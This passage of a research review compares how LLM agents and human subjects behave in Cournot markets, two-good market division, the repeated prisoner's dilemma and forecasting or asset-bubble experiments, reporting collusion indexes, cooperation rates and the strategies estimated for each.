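Students in the long Cournot experiment also returned to collusion faster with new rivals than they had the first time. But those students had all played 400 rounds already, while Cahyono's newcomers had no memory of earlier play. A closer comparison would pair two LLM sellers that had each colluded with another seller, and let both keep their notes. It would also need a market where sellers with no earlier play start near the Nash price, so that a return to high prices couldn't be mistaken for the model's usual opening price.

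## Quantity-setting markets run with language models alone

People tend to collude less when they choose quantities than when they choose prices. There is less evidence on LLM agents in quantity-setting games than in price-setting games, and the results are mixed. Some markets reach the joint-profit benchmark within a few rounds, and others settle at the Nash equilibrium. In some, the firms look collusive on one measure even though they produce more than the Nash output.

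### One model against three kinds of opponent

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), each firm chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its unit cost. In the two-firm market, the price is 300/Q, where Q is total output. At the Nash benchmark, each firm invests the maximum of 15, makes 150 units at a unit cost of 0.5, sells them at a price of 1 and earns a profit of 60. Each agent saw its own past decisions, costs and profits, as well as total output and the price, but not the demand formula or its rival's profits.

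The first opponent was a program that produced the Nash output in every period. GPT-4 found the most profitable output and investment in all three runs, after 30 periods on average. GPT-4o did so in two of three runs and GPT-4 Turbo in one.

The next opponent was a program that always chose the best response to the previous period's output. Over the last 100 of 300 periods, GPT-4's three markets had average prices of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01.

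Two GPT-4 agents then played each other in nine runs of 300 periods. In the last 50 periods, average prices ranged from 1.1 to more than 1.8 times the Nash price, and some firms produced only half their Nash output. The highest prices are "up to 200% above" Nash in the paper's abstract, which would be triple the Nash price, but roughly 200% of Nash, or double, in its results.

GPT-4 did not produce too little against the two programs, so its behaviour depends on its opponent and is not a fixed habit of restricting output. The size of the incentives doesn't explain the difference. If two firms each make 75 units, each earns 97.5, and either could earn about 110 by expanding to 137 units. GPT-4 would have given up a similar amount of profit by producing 75 units against the fixed program, yet there it found the better output every time.

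But the programs were also easier opponents. A fixed or predictable rival gives clear feedback, whereas two agents that are both exploring each keep changing the market the other is trying to learn about. The prompt also gave GPT-4 the Nash output at the start, by telling each agent that it had recently made 150 units at a price of 1.

GPT-4's convergence to the Nash output against the best-responding program doesn't show whether it anticipates how a rival will react. In most Cournot games, a patient firm can earn more against such a rival by producing more than the Nash output. In the linear example at the start of this report, it would make 49.5 units instead of 33 and earn 1,225 instead of 1,089. But with Deshpande and Jacobson's demand curve, the most profitable output to hold against a best responder is the Nash output itself.

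Deshpande and Jacobson give two reasons to think that the high prices were deliberate. First, GPT-4's investment stayed close to optimal while its output did not. But investment was a much easier decision, because the maximum was always the best choice and the prompt repeatedly stated the maximum. Second, when both firms switch to best responses in a simulation, they reach the Nash equilibrium within about three periods. But the simulation shows what a program that had the demand curve could do, and GPT-4 did not have it. No test made one firm expand its output to see whether the other would punish it, so it remains unclear why GPT-4 restricted its output.

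### Five firms of different sizes

In a market of five GPT-4 firms with Nash shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, average prices were 12% to 32% above Nash in three runs. The four largest firms produced less than their Nash output. The smallest produced more, and its profit rose to over twice the Nash level. A six-firm market gave similar results, with prices 8% to 20% above Nash.

The smallest firm behaved as a selfish best responder would. If the other four firms cut their combined output from 950 units to 750, the smallest firm's most profitable output rises from 50 to about 138. The larger firms would also have gained by expanding when their rivals cut back, so best responding does not explain their restraint. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest firms with best-responding programs, prices fell almost to the Nash equilibrium level.

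Human groups of four or five usually produce the Nash output or more, so these agents were more collusive than people. The experiment can't isolate the effect of adding firms, because the five firms also differ in size and cost.

### Two firms and two goods

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied market division, in which each firm leaves one product to its rival. The first version of the paper used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. A revision uses six newer models, which are GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two copies of the same model compete for 50 rounds without knowing how many there will be, and in each round they see data from the previous 15. The price of each good is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity of that good. In the main setting, each firm can make one good for 40 per unit and the other for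 50, and its rival's costs are reversed.

Specialisation has two common measures. The coefficient of variation compares a firm's output of the two goods, and is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts and 1 if it makes only one good. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up firms' squared market shares for one good, so it is 0.5 if two firms split the sales equally and 1 if one firm has them all.

Neither measure is a direct sign of collusion, because firms with different costs partly specialise even when they compete. At the Nash benchmark, each firm makes 46.7 units of its cheaper good and 26.7 of the other, and the price is 63.3. At the joint-profit benchmark, each makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other, and the price is 70. If each firm made only its cheaper good but total output stayed at the Nash level, the market would be fully divided, yet buyers would still pay the Nash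 price. The collusion index would be 0 on price and 0.75 on profit, entirely because the firms would save on costs.

Cost differences of this size don't justify complete division, though. If a firm makes 60 units of its cheaper good, its rival can sell 20 units of that good and earn 200 per round on top of the 1,800 from its own. The prompt even recommended experimenting with changes of 15 to 20 units. Lin and colleagues report that agents never re-entered a market they had left, and infer that the agents expected retaliation. Another possible explanation is the prompt's advice that making none of a product may be justified, "especially when marginal costs are high".

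The most convincing evidence of market division comes from a market with costs of 49 and 50, where competing firms would split each good about 51% to 49%. GPT-4.1 still divided the market in the run that Lin and colleagues present, so division doesn't require a large cost difference.

To find out whether buyers are worse off, Lin and colleagues calculate consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. In their example run with costs of 40 and 50, GPT-4.1 divided the market completely and consumer surplus was 72.6% of its Nash level. This corresponds to a price of about 68.8 and a collusion index of 0.81. Many of the six models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to harm buyers.

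### Divided markets with low prices

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their baseline had no rules against collusion and included 15 runs of each of the six possible pairings, counting each model paired with itself, for 90 runs in total. They graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based only on specialisation and concentration. The average grade was 3.1, and half of the runs were graded severe. Averages ranged from 2.8 for two copies of Gemini to 3.6 for GPT-5 Mini paired with Gemini, so market division also occurs with newer models and between different models.

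These grades don't show that prices were high. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in the first version of Lin's study often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If each firm makes 80 units of the good it produces more cheaply, total output of each good is 85 and the price is 57.5, which is below the Nash price. The collusion index is −0.88 and buyers are better off than at Nash, but the grading system would still class the market as severely collusive.

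The profit data don't show whether newer models raise prices either. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.6 for the baseline, but this figure seems to compare the profit from a whole run with the Nash profit from a single round. The replication therefore confirms that newer models specialise, but not that they raise prices.

### Full cooperation in five rounds, and none in ten

Simpler markets with one good have produced opposite results. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, describe a run with two Gemini agents in which the Nash output is 5 per firm and joint profit is highest at 3.75 per firm. Both agents started at 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and both were at 3.75 by the fifth. They began to raise output again in the last two of the ten rounds, much as people do when they know a game is about to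 end. Agents told to consider only the current round produced the Nash output.

Yao and colleagues also tested how one firm reacts when the other's output is forced to change, which Deshpande and Jacobson did not. When they forced one firm to expand to 5.625, the other raised its output to 5, slightly more than the best reply of 4.69. When they cut the first firm's output to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75, although its best reply was 6.25. This is closer to the matching that students learned over hundreds of rounds than to choosing the best reply. However, the evidence is a single illustrated run, and for another game in the same study, the prompt told agents to signal cooperation, match it and punish cheating.

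In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025), by contrast, output in two-firm and three-firm markets moved towards the Nash equilibrium within ten rounds. These agents could not see each other's decisions, and the researchers had connected the model to a database of supply-chain textbooks and training materials. Either feature could have favoured Nash play.

### Converting the results to one scale

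The scores below are based on quantity because the index can't be calculated on price for Deshpande and Jacobson's markets. Total revenue is constant in those markets, so the firms' joint profit keeps rising as output approaches zero. With zero output as the joint-profit benchmark, the index for those markets is 1 minus the ratio of the Nash price to the observed price.

| Market | Collusion index |
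|---|---|
| Two Gemini firms, one run, round 5 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1, two goods, example run | 0.81 |
| Two GPT-4 firms, periods 251–300 | About 0.1 to more than 0.4 |
| Five GPT-4 firms, periods 251–300 | About 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Supply-chain model, two or three firms, after several rounds | About 0 |
| Two goods, 80 units of one and 5 of the other | −0.88 |

The GPT-4 scores are low partly because of the benchmark. Halving output gives a score of only 0.5 in that market, while cutting it by a quarter is full collusion in a linear two-firm market. Pairs of people have averaged anywhere from slightly below 0 to about 0.5, so nearly any two-firm result in the table falls within the human range. The human experiments in this report involve one good, so they provide no benchmark for market division.

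### Copying the most profitable rival

People can also produce more than the Nash benchmark, because copying the most profitable rival pushes output up. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) reviews the theory of why this process ends at the Walrasian outcome. In the linear example, two firms that each make 49.5 units earn nothing. If one cuts back to 40, it earns 380, but its rival earns 470, so a firm that compares itself with its rival will reverse the cut.

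An imitator can even earn more than a rival that chooses its best response. If the imitator makes 49.5 units and the rival responds with 24.75, the imitator earns 1,225 and the rival 613. Ding and colleagues show that when firms can also copy each other's decision rules, a market can end up with only imitators or only best responders.

In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) found that some people copied successful rivals if they had the information to do so, which made markets more competitive, while others moved towards their best reply. According to the published version (1999), people also competed less fiercely when they knew more about demand and costs.

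Some LLM firms have produced more than the Nash output too. This happened in the 80-to-5 markets and in one GPT-4o run against the best-responding program, where the average price of 0.85 implies total output about 17% above Nash. Imitation is an unlikely cause, because none of the LLM markets described here showed agents their rivals' individual profits. In the two-good markets, a more likely cause is the prompt's warning that making more than 100 units in total would lose money, which may have encouraged the models to produce nearly that much.

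Yao and colleagues' larger markets suggest that models may respond to information differently from people. Their agents cooperated when they could see each rival's output and behaved erratically when they saw only the total. People, by contrast, compete harder when they see individual outputs and profits. The two findings aren't directly comparable because the agents did not see their rivals' profits, although they could estimate them by assuming their rivals were like themselves.

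### A same-protocol experiment

No published study appears to have given LLM agents the protocol of a classic human Cournot experiment. *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1998) compared markets where people saw each rival's quantity and profit with markets where they saw only aggregate information, such as total output. The smallest useful study would repeat that comparison with LLM agents. They should receive the original instructions, payoffs and number of rounds, without the advice on exploration or cooperation that LLM prompts often include.

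Two conditions with 25 markets each would probably be enough. If the collusion index varies between markets with a standard deviation of 0.5, this design has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4, the low end of the human estimates. With four firms per market and 40 rounds, the experiment would take 8,000 decisions per model.

The decisions would also show whether agents imitate. Suppose three firms in a four-firm version of the linear example make 19.8 units each, the Nash output, and the fourth makes 25. The fourth earns the most, so an imitator among the other three would raise its output to 25, even though its best reply is to cut to 17.2. Repeating the experiment with different costs and demand would help to separate reasoning from memorised answers.

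Researchers should compare the distribution of language models' choices with that of human subjects, as well as the averages, because a model could match people's average output without ever choosing the quantities they chose most often. *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses data from 64 students in two-firm Cournot markets and 66 in three-firm ones. The students' choices cluster at round numbers, with peaks at 15 and 25 in the two-firm markets and at 20 in the three-firm markets.

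## The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each firm in the linear Cournot example had to choose between making 24.75 units, half the monopoly output, and 33 units, the Nash output. Each would earn 1,225 if both made 24.75 units and 1,089 if both made 33. If one made 24.75 and the other made 33, the first would earn 1,021 and the second 1,361. A firm earns more in the current round by making 33 units, whatever its rival does, but both firms earn more if they both make 24.75 than if they both make 33. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which restricting output counts as cooperating and expanding it counts as defecting.

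The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of collusion because it keeps the conflict between short-run and long-run profit and removes nearly everything else. Players can't misjudge demand, overshoot the joint-profit price or anchor on a price ceiling, as LLM sellers may have done in the pricing experiments. Researchers usually measure cooperation as the share of cooperative choices, so a player who chooses at random scores 50%. Economists know much more about how people respond to the continuation probability in this game than in any oligopoly game.

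### Two thresholds for cooperation

A player who defects against a cooperator earns T (temptation), and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). Each player earns R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. Many experiments use T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set at 32, 40 or 48.

With δ as the continuation probability, the earlier condition for a grim trigger to sustain cooperation becomes

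δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 40, this threshold is 10/25, or 0.40. Above it, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but the calculation assumes that the opponent will cooperate. A more cautious player might think the opponent equally likely to use a grim trigger or to defect in every round. Cooperating throughout with a grim-trigger player is worth R/(1 − δ), while defecting pays T once and P in every later round, so the expected payoffs are

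- grim trigger: ½ × R/(1 − δ) + ½ × [S + δP/(1 − δ)]
- always defect: ½ × [T + δP/(1 − δ)] + ½ × P/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 2(1 − δ) and cancelling the common terms leaves R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S) as the condition for the grim trigger to do at least as well, or

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

With R = 40, the second threshold is 23/38, or 0.61. Economists call cooperation risk dominant above this threshold. The expected totals below show why the two thresholds differ.

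| Continuation probability | Own strategy | Opponent uses grim trigger | Opponent always defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Grim trigger | 80 | 37 | 58.5 |
| 0.50 | Always defect | 75 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 0.75 | Grim trigger | 160 | 87 | 123.5 |
| 0.75 | Always defect | 125 | 100 | 112.5 |

At a continuation probability of 0.50, a player who is sure the opponent uses a grim trigger earns more by cooperating (80 against 75), but should defect if less than 72% confident of this. At 0.75, 27% confidence is enough to cooperate. In the two-output Cournot game above, cooperation can be an equilibrium once the continuation probability reaches 0.50, and it becomes risk-dominant at 0.60.

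### How people play

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from experiments on this game. People are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but cooperation becomes common only when it is the better choice even for players who are fairly unsure whether their opponents will cooperate. With R = 40, people cooperate in 21% of decisions at a continuation probability of 0.50, which meets only the first condition, and in 60% at 0.75, which meets both.

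The pattern grows stronger as subjects gain experience. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation declines to a low level over successive supergames when it can't be an equilibrium, and tends to grow when it is risk dominant.

People also cooperate more when they don't know which round will be the last. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), compared games that ended at random with fixed-length games of the same average length. With an average of four rounds, people cooperated 38% of the time when the ending was random and 21% when they knew it in advance. With only one round, the two games are identical, and people cooperated about equally often (9% and 10%).

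Most people's choices fit one of three strategies: always defecting, the grim trigger and tit-for-tat.

### Estimating strategies from choices

Researchers infer these strategies from players' choices with the strategy frequency estimation method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette developed for their 2011 experiment. For each strategy on a list of candidates, they work out what it prescribes in every round, given the play so far, and count how often each player deviated from it. The method assumes that players occasionally make mistakes, so a few deviations don't rule a strategy out.

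Suppose an opponent plays C D C C C, where C is cooperate and D is defect, and the player plays C C D C C. If players make mistakes 5% of the time, the candidates fit the player's choices as follows.

| Candidate strategy | Choices it would have made | Mismatches | Probability of the observed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C | 0 | 0.774 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 1 | 0.041 |
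| Grim trigger | C C D D D | 2 | 0.002 |
| Always defect | D D D D D | 4 | 0.000006 |

A computer then searches for the mistake rate and the mix of strategies that make the choices of the whole group most likely. If φₛ is the share of players who use strategy s, and σ is the probability of following a strategy correctly in any round, the computer maximises

Σᵢ ln( Σₛ φₛ × σ^(matches) × (1 − σ)^(mismatches) ),

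where the first sum runs over players and the second over strategies. The result describes the group and doesn't assign a strategy to each player with certainty.

Without some defection, the method can't distinguish tit-for-tat, the grim trigger and unconditional cooperation, because all three fit perfectly when both players cooperate in every round. This is a particular problem for language models, since many pairs of them cooperate almost all the time. The estimates also depend on the list of candidate strategies, because a strategy that isn't on it can't receive a share.

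### GPT-3.5 in twelve versions of the game

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023) compared people, Q-learning programs and GPT-3.5 in twelve versions of the game, which combined three rewards with four continuation probabilities. They recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam for four of the versions and took the human data for the other eight from earlier experiments. The recruits played up to 15 supergames, changed opponents after each one and earned 22.54 euros on average.

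For each version, the researchers ran 250 conversations between two copies of the March 2023 release of GPT-3.5. The instructions resembled those given to human subjects and did not name the game. The agents had to answer control questions before playing, and the prompt in every round restated the continuation probability and the goal of maximising total payoff.

The table gives cooperation rates. For people at δ = 0.95 and R = 32, it uses a figure that the researchers later corrected. "Confidence needed" is how sure a player must be that the opponent uses a grim trigger before cooperating becomes the better choice. The Q-learning programs have a one-round memory and use the researchers' baseline settings.

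| Continuation probability | R | Confidence needed | People | Q-learning | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | Never pays | 8% | 0% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 72% | 21% | 0% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 48 | 38% | 45% | 3% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 81% | 19% | 0% | 76% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 27% | 60% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 16% | 68% | 31% | 78% |
| 0.90 | 32 | 22% | 36% | 9% | 79% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 9% | 80% | 39% | 81% |
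| 0.90 | 48 | 6% | 89% | 66% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 10% | 52% | 38% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 5% | 83% | 55% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 3% | 88% | 60% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 cooperated about equally often regardless of the incentives. Averaged over the three rewards (R), raising the continuation probability (δ) from 0.50 to 0.95 increased human cooperation by 49 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by 1. But in the four versions for which the researchers recruited their own participants (R of 40 or 48, δ of 0.90 or 0.95), the model's cooperation rate was within 8 points of the human rate, so a study with only those versions would have reported a good match.

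Even in those four versions, humans and GPT-3.5 used different strategies. Tit-for-tat, the grim trigger and their variants make up an estimated 83% to 95% of the humans' strategies but only around 40% to 60% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 more often than humans cooperated unconditionally or used win-stay-lose-shift, which means cooperating only if both players made the same choice in the previous round. In the version where cooperation can't be an equilibrium, only an estimated 5% of GPT-3.5 agents used the strategy of always defecting.

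Two differences in procedure may have widened the gap. Every GPT-3.5 game lasted ten rounds, although the agents were told it could end at any time. At a continuation probability of 0.50, a human game had only a 1 in 512 chance of lasting that long. The GPT-3.5 agents also played a single supergame, so they had no earlier opponents to learn from. That matters most in games with weak incentives to cooperate, where people learn to defect. Neither difference is likely to explain the 68-point gap at the lowest settings.

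GPT-3.5 is now mainly of historical interest. A revised version of *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on Q-learning and mentions the GPT-3.5 result only in the conclusion. Q-learning programs respond to incentives roughly as people do but usually cooperate less. At the baseline settings, they cooperated less than people in all twelve versions of the game, although the difference was significant in only eight. With much more exploration during training, they cooperated slightly more than people in the versions most favourable to cooperation.

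Many of the Q-learning programs also learned to cooperate only after a round in which both players defected, so two such programs alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. People never seem to do this. When the researchers trained the programs in groups of ten with changing opponents, as in the human experiments, this strategy disappeared and cooperation mostly relied on the grim trigger. Cooperation also fell below 10% in all but two versions. The Q-learning programs therefore roughly reproduce the human treatment effects, but not the levels of cooperation or the strategies. GPT-3.5 comes close to human cooperation levels in a few versions but does not reproduce the treatment effects.

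### Newer models and the continuation probability

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated Dal Bó's 2005 experiment with six models. Each session had 24 agents, four from each model, and the prompt cast them as undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. Agents changed opponents after every supergame and often played against other models. The first two results columns in the table are for the same one-round game, worded differently.

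| Players | Told there is one round | δ = 0 | δ = 0.50 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| All six models | 16% | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 | 38% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

At 0.75, the models' average equals the human average, but only GPT-4o is individually close to it. The models' average depends on how many agents of each type the researchers included, as it did in Hillenbrand and colleagues' mixed pool of pricing models.

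The thresholds in the models' game are 0.54 and 0.67, so a player who followed the theory would cooperate much more at a continuation probability of 0.75 than at 0.50, but none of the models did. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated more when the probability rose from 0 (a one-round game) to 0.50, by about as much as people did, but then cooperated less at 0.75. These estimates are noisy because each model's figure for the one-round game is based on only 32 decisions.

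Claude 3.5 cooperated in 12 of 32 decisions when the prompt stated that the game would last one round, and in all 32 when it said the game would continue with probability zero. This effect of the wording is too large to be noise. Zheng and colleagues suggest that any mention of a possible future triggers a habit of cooperation. If so, a researcher who compared only games with known and random endings could mistake a response to wording for an understanding of repeated play.

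GPT-4 may also be insensitive to changes in the continuation probability, the feature that influences human cooperation most. *Playing Against the Machine* cites evidence of this, though its main experiment pairs people with GPT-5.2.

### Fixed and changing opponents

Besides changing the continuation probability, experimenters can vary how much the future matters by keeping opponents fixed or changing them between rounds. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares these two conditions over 100 rounds, using five small open models and published data from about 190 people. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed opponent and in 28.5% when opponents changed.

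Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated more than 87% of the time with both fixed and changing opponents, and Qwen never defected. On average, the models cooperated slightly less with fixed opponents than with changing ones, the reverse of the human pattern, but individual models differed. Phi cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed opponent and 50% with changing ones, and Llama also cooperated less with a fixed opponent. Gemma, like people, cooperated more with a fixed opponent (93% versus 88%), but the difference was much smaller than in people.

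This is weak evidence about how models respond to changing opponents, because no agent in the second condition faced a changing group. The prompt said that opponents would change, but the agent played a model with no memory. Gao and Raffo also removed the history with a particular opponent from the prompt. They appear to have run each model only once per condition, so Gemma's five-point difference could be due to chance. The agents had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning.

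The high level of cooperation is harder to dismiss. Qwen earned 300 points over the 100 rounds with changing opponents, so its opponents must have cooperated throughout. It could have earned 400 by always defecting, because an opponent without memory can't retaliate. People who expect to meet somebody new usually defect.

### Forgiveness and unconditional cooperation

A high cooperation rate can come from a player who rewards cooperation or from one who ignores what the opponent does. To separate the two, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability in *Nicer Than Humans*. When the opponent usually defected, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 behaved most like grim-trigger players, whereas people in unfavourable conditions tend to defect from the start. When the opponent cooperated more than about 60% of the time, the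 two models cooperated unconditionally. Llama 3 kept to the grim trigger and so was closer to people, who rely on tit-for-tat or the grim trigger in favourable conditions.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) paired GPT-4 with an agent that defects once and then cooperates. GPT-4 tends not to forgive the single defection. A tit-for-tat player would return to cooperation after one round of retaliation, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 can tolerate defection in a large minority of rounds. The title *Nicer Than Humans* therefore doesn't describe language models in general.

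### Differences between developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates appear to pool ten games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and of games about contributing to a common fund. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds.

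The range partly reflects differences in opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played both each other and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defecting. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. Anthropic's cheaper models had a cooperation rate of about 40%, compared with about 70% for its frontier models, but the different opponents could account for some of that gap.

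Comparisons between model generations are more convincing when the models faced the same opponents. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Replacing a model with its successor can therefore change an experiment's result more than most treatments economists study.

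Models with similar averages also behaved differently at the end of the game. People cooperate in about 10% to 20% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated nearly 100% of the time at the start and 57% of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not reason backwards from the last round. Their responses to opponents make the second explanation plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% after one defected. Two players who started by cooperating, followed that rule and never thought about the ending would cooperate about 59% of the time in round 10. The opponents in the experiment were fixed strategies, so the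 closeness to 57% is partly coincidence, but a habit of reciprocating could produce a similar figure.

### Why some studies find a match

A model with a nearly constant cooperation rate will match people in any game where people cooperate at a similar rate. GPT-3.5 matched them when cooperation was very attractive and exceeded them by up to 68 percentage points when it wasn't. Affonso cites research in which suitably calibrated models reproduced average human cooperation across a range of classic games. That finding is compatible with the failures described here, since calibration can correct a model's average without making it respond to a new incentive as people do.

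How much a model cooperates also depends on its opponent. The rule that Claude Opus 4.6 followed would produce 93% cooperation against a player who always cooperates and about 5% against one who always defects. One study could therefore find the model too cooperative and another find it too selfish, even though it used the same strategy in both. The choice of opponent matters less for models such as Qwen 2.5 that cooperate whatever the other player does.

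The most informative inexpensive test would set R = 40 and compare continuation probabilities of 0.50 and 0.75, between which human cooperation rises from 21% to 60%. If a model responded as strongly, about 24 first-round choices per condition, each from a separate game, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Estimating the difference precisely enough to compare it with the human one would take more choices. The agents should also play several supergames and remember the earlier ones, because much of the human response to incentives develops with experience.

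Passing that test wouldn't guarantee human-like behaviour in a market. Kasberger and colleagues warn that a game with two actions may miss much of the strategy in an oligopoly, where firms can choose how severely to punish a rival. GPT-4's behaviour supports this warning. It tends to punish a single defection permanently in the prisoner's dilemma, but it barely responded to a rival's price cuts in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment.

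## Variation and learning in other market experiments

Oligopoly studies of language models mostly report averages. Few compare people and models in the same game on how outcomes differ between markets or how play develops round by round. Experiments on price forecasting, asset trading, auctions and repair services provide more of this evidence. In most of them, agents running on a single model vary much less than people do.

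### Forecasts that move the price

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Six participants forecast a price in each of 50 periods. The average of their forecasts, f, then determines the price, apart from a small random term:

- positive feedback: price = 20/21 × (f + 3)
- negative feedback: price = 20/21 × (123 − f)

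Positive feedback resembles a stock market, where traders who expect a higher price buy more and push the price up. Negative feedback resembles a crop market, where farmers who expect a high price grow more and push the price down. In both cases the equilibrium price is 60, because if everyone forecasts 60, the price will be 60.

Participants earn more the closer their forecasts are to the price, and nothing if they miss by 7 or more. If everyone forecasts 50 under positive feedback, the price is 50.5, so everyone earns over 99% of the maximum even though the price is almost 10 below equilibrium. Under negative feedback, the same forecasts lead to a price of 69.5, and nobody earns anything. Participants therefore have a strong reason to revise forecasts that are far from equilibrium under negative feedback, but hardly any under positive feedback.

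With negative feedback, people typically reached the equilibrium within 10 periods, GPT-4 within 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 in about 25. With positive feedback, people's prices fluctuated widely and sometimes never settled. GPT-3.5's prices had large but slower swings, while GPT-4's soon settled slightly above 60, as those of one human group did. Both models thus reproduced the main treatment effect, that prices converge to equilibrium faster and more reliably with negative feedback.

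The researchers also estimated each participant's forecasting rule, including how strongly the forecast followed the latest price change. For people, this coefficient averaged 0.67 with positive feedback, so a price rise of 3 added about 2 to the forecast. With negative feedback, it averaged zero. GPT-4's figures were similar, while GPT-3.5 followed price trends more strongly than people did.

However, people's rules were more diverse than the models'. With positive feedback, some people started from the last price and added the trend, while others adjusted their earlier forecasts gradually. The models had no distinct group that started from the last price. The paper shows the difference in spread only in a plot, so it doesn't establish how much less the models varied.

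### Asset bubbles

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, compared people and LLMs in an asset market. Traders bought and sold shares for 30 rounds. A share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round, cash earned 5% interest, and the experimenters bought back all shares for 14 at the end. Since 0.7/0.05 is also 14, a share was worth 14 in every round. They ran 19 markets with a total of 342 people, and three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market.

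People paid 31.31 on average, with a standard deviation of 16.42 and a maximum of 102. The models' average prices ranged from 13.43 to 18.17 and their standard deviations from 0.87 to 2.13, and none of their prices exceeded 22. The standard deviation of human prices was nearly eight times that of the most variable model. Henning and colleagues conclude that language models trade close to fundamental value and produce only muted bubbles.

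Later studies show that this conclusion depends on the model. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran a 20-round version with 14 models and no human subjects. Prices stayed almost exactly at 14 with DeepSeek V3, but were typically off by about 10 with GPT-4o Mini and 11 with Llama 3.1 70B. The average human price in the earlier study was typically off by about 21.

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a forecasting task from a 2008 human experiment. The task has positive feedback, a fundamental value of 60 and a cap of 1,000 on forecasts. They defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

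| Six forecasters per market | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 6 | 204 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 255 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 187 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | No bubble | No bubble |

Four models produced a bubble in every market, ten never produced one, and only Qwen3-32B produced bubbles in some markets but not others. Qwen3-14B came closest to people overall, but its bubbles grew more than twice as fast as theirs and took nearly three times as long to deflate.

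Copies of the same model usually made somewhat different forecasts, but these differences rarely changed whether a bubble formed. One likely reason is that the price depends on the average of six forecasts, so independent differences largely cancel out.

### Reserve prices with more bidders

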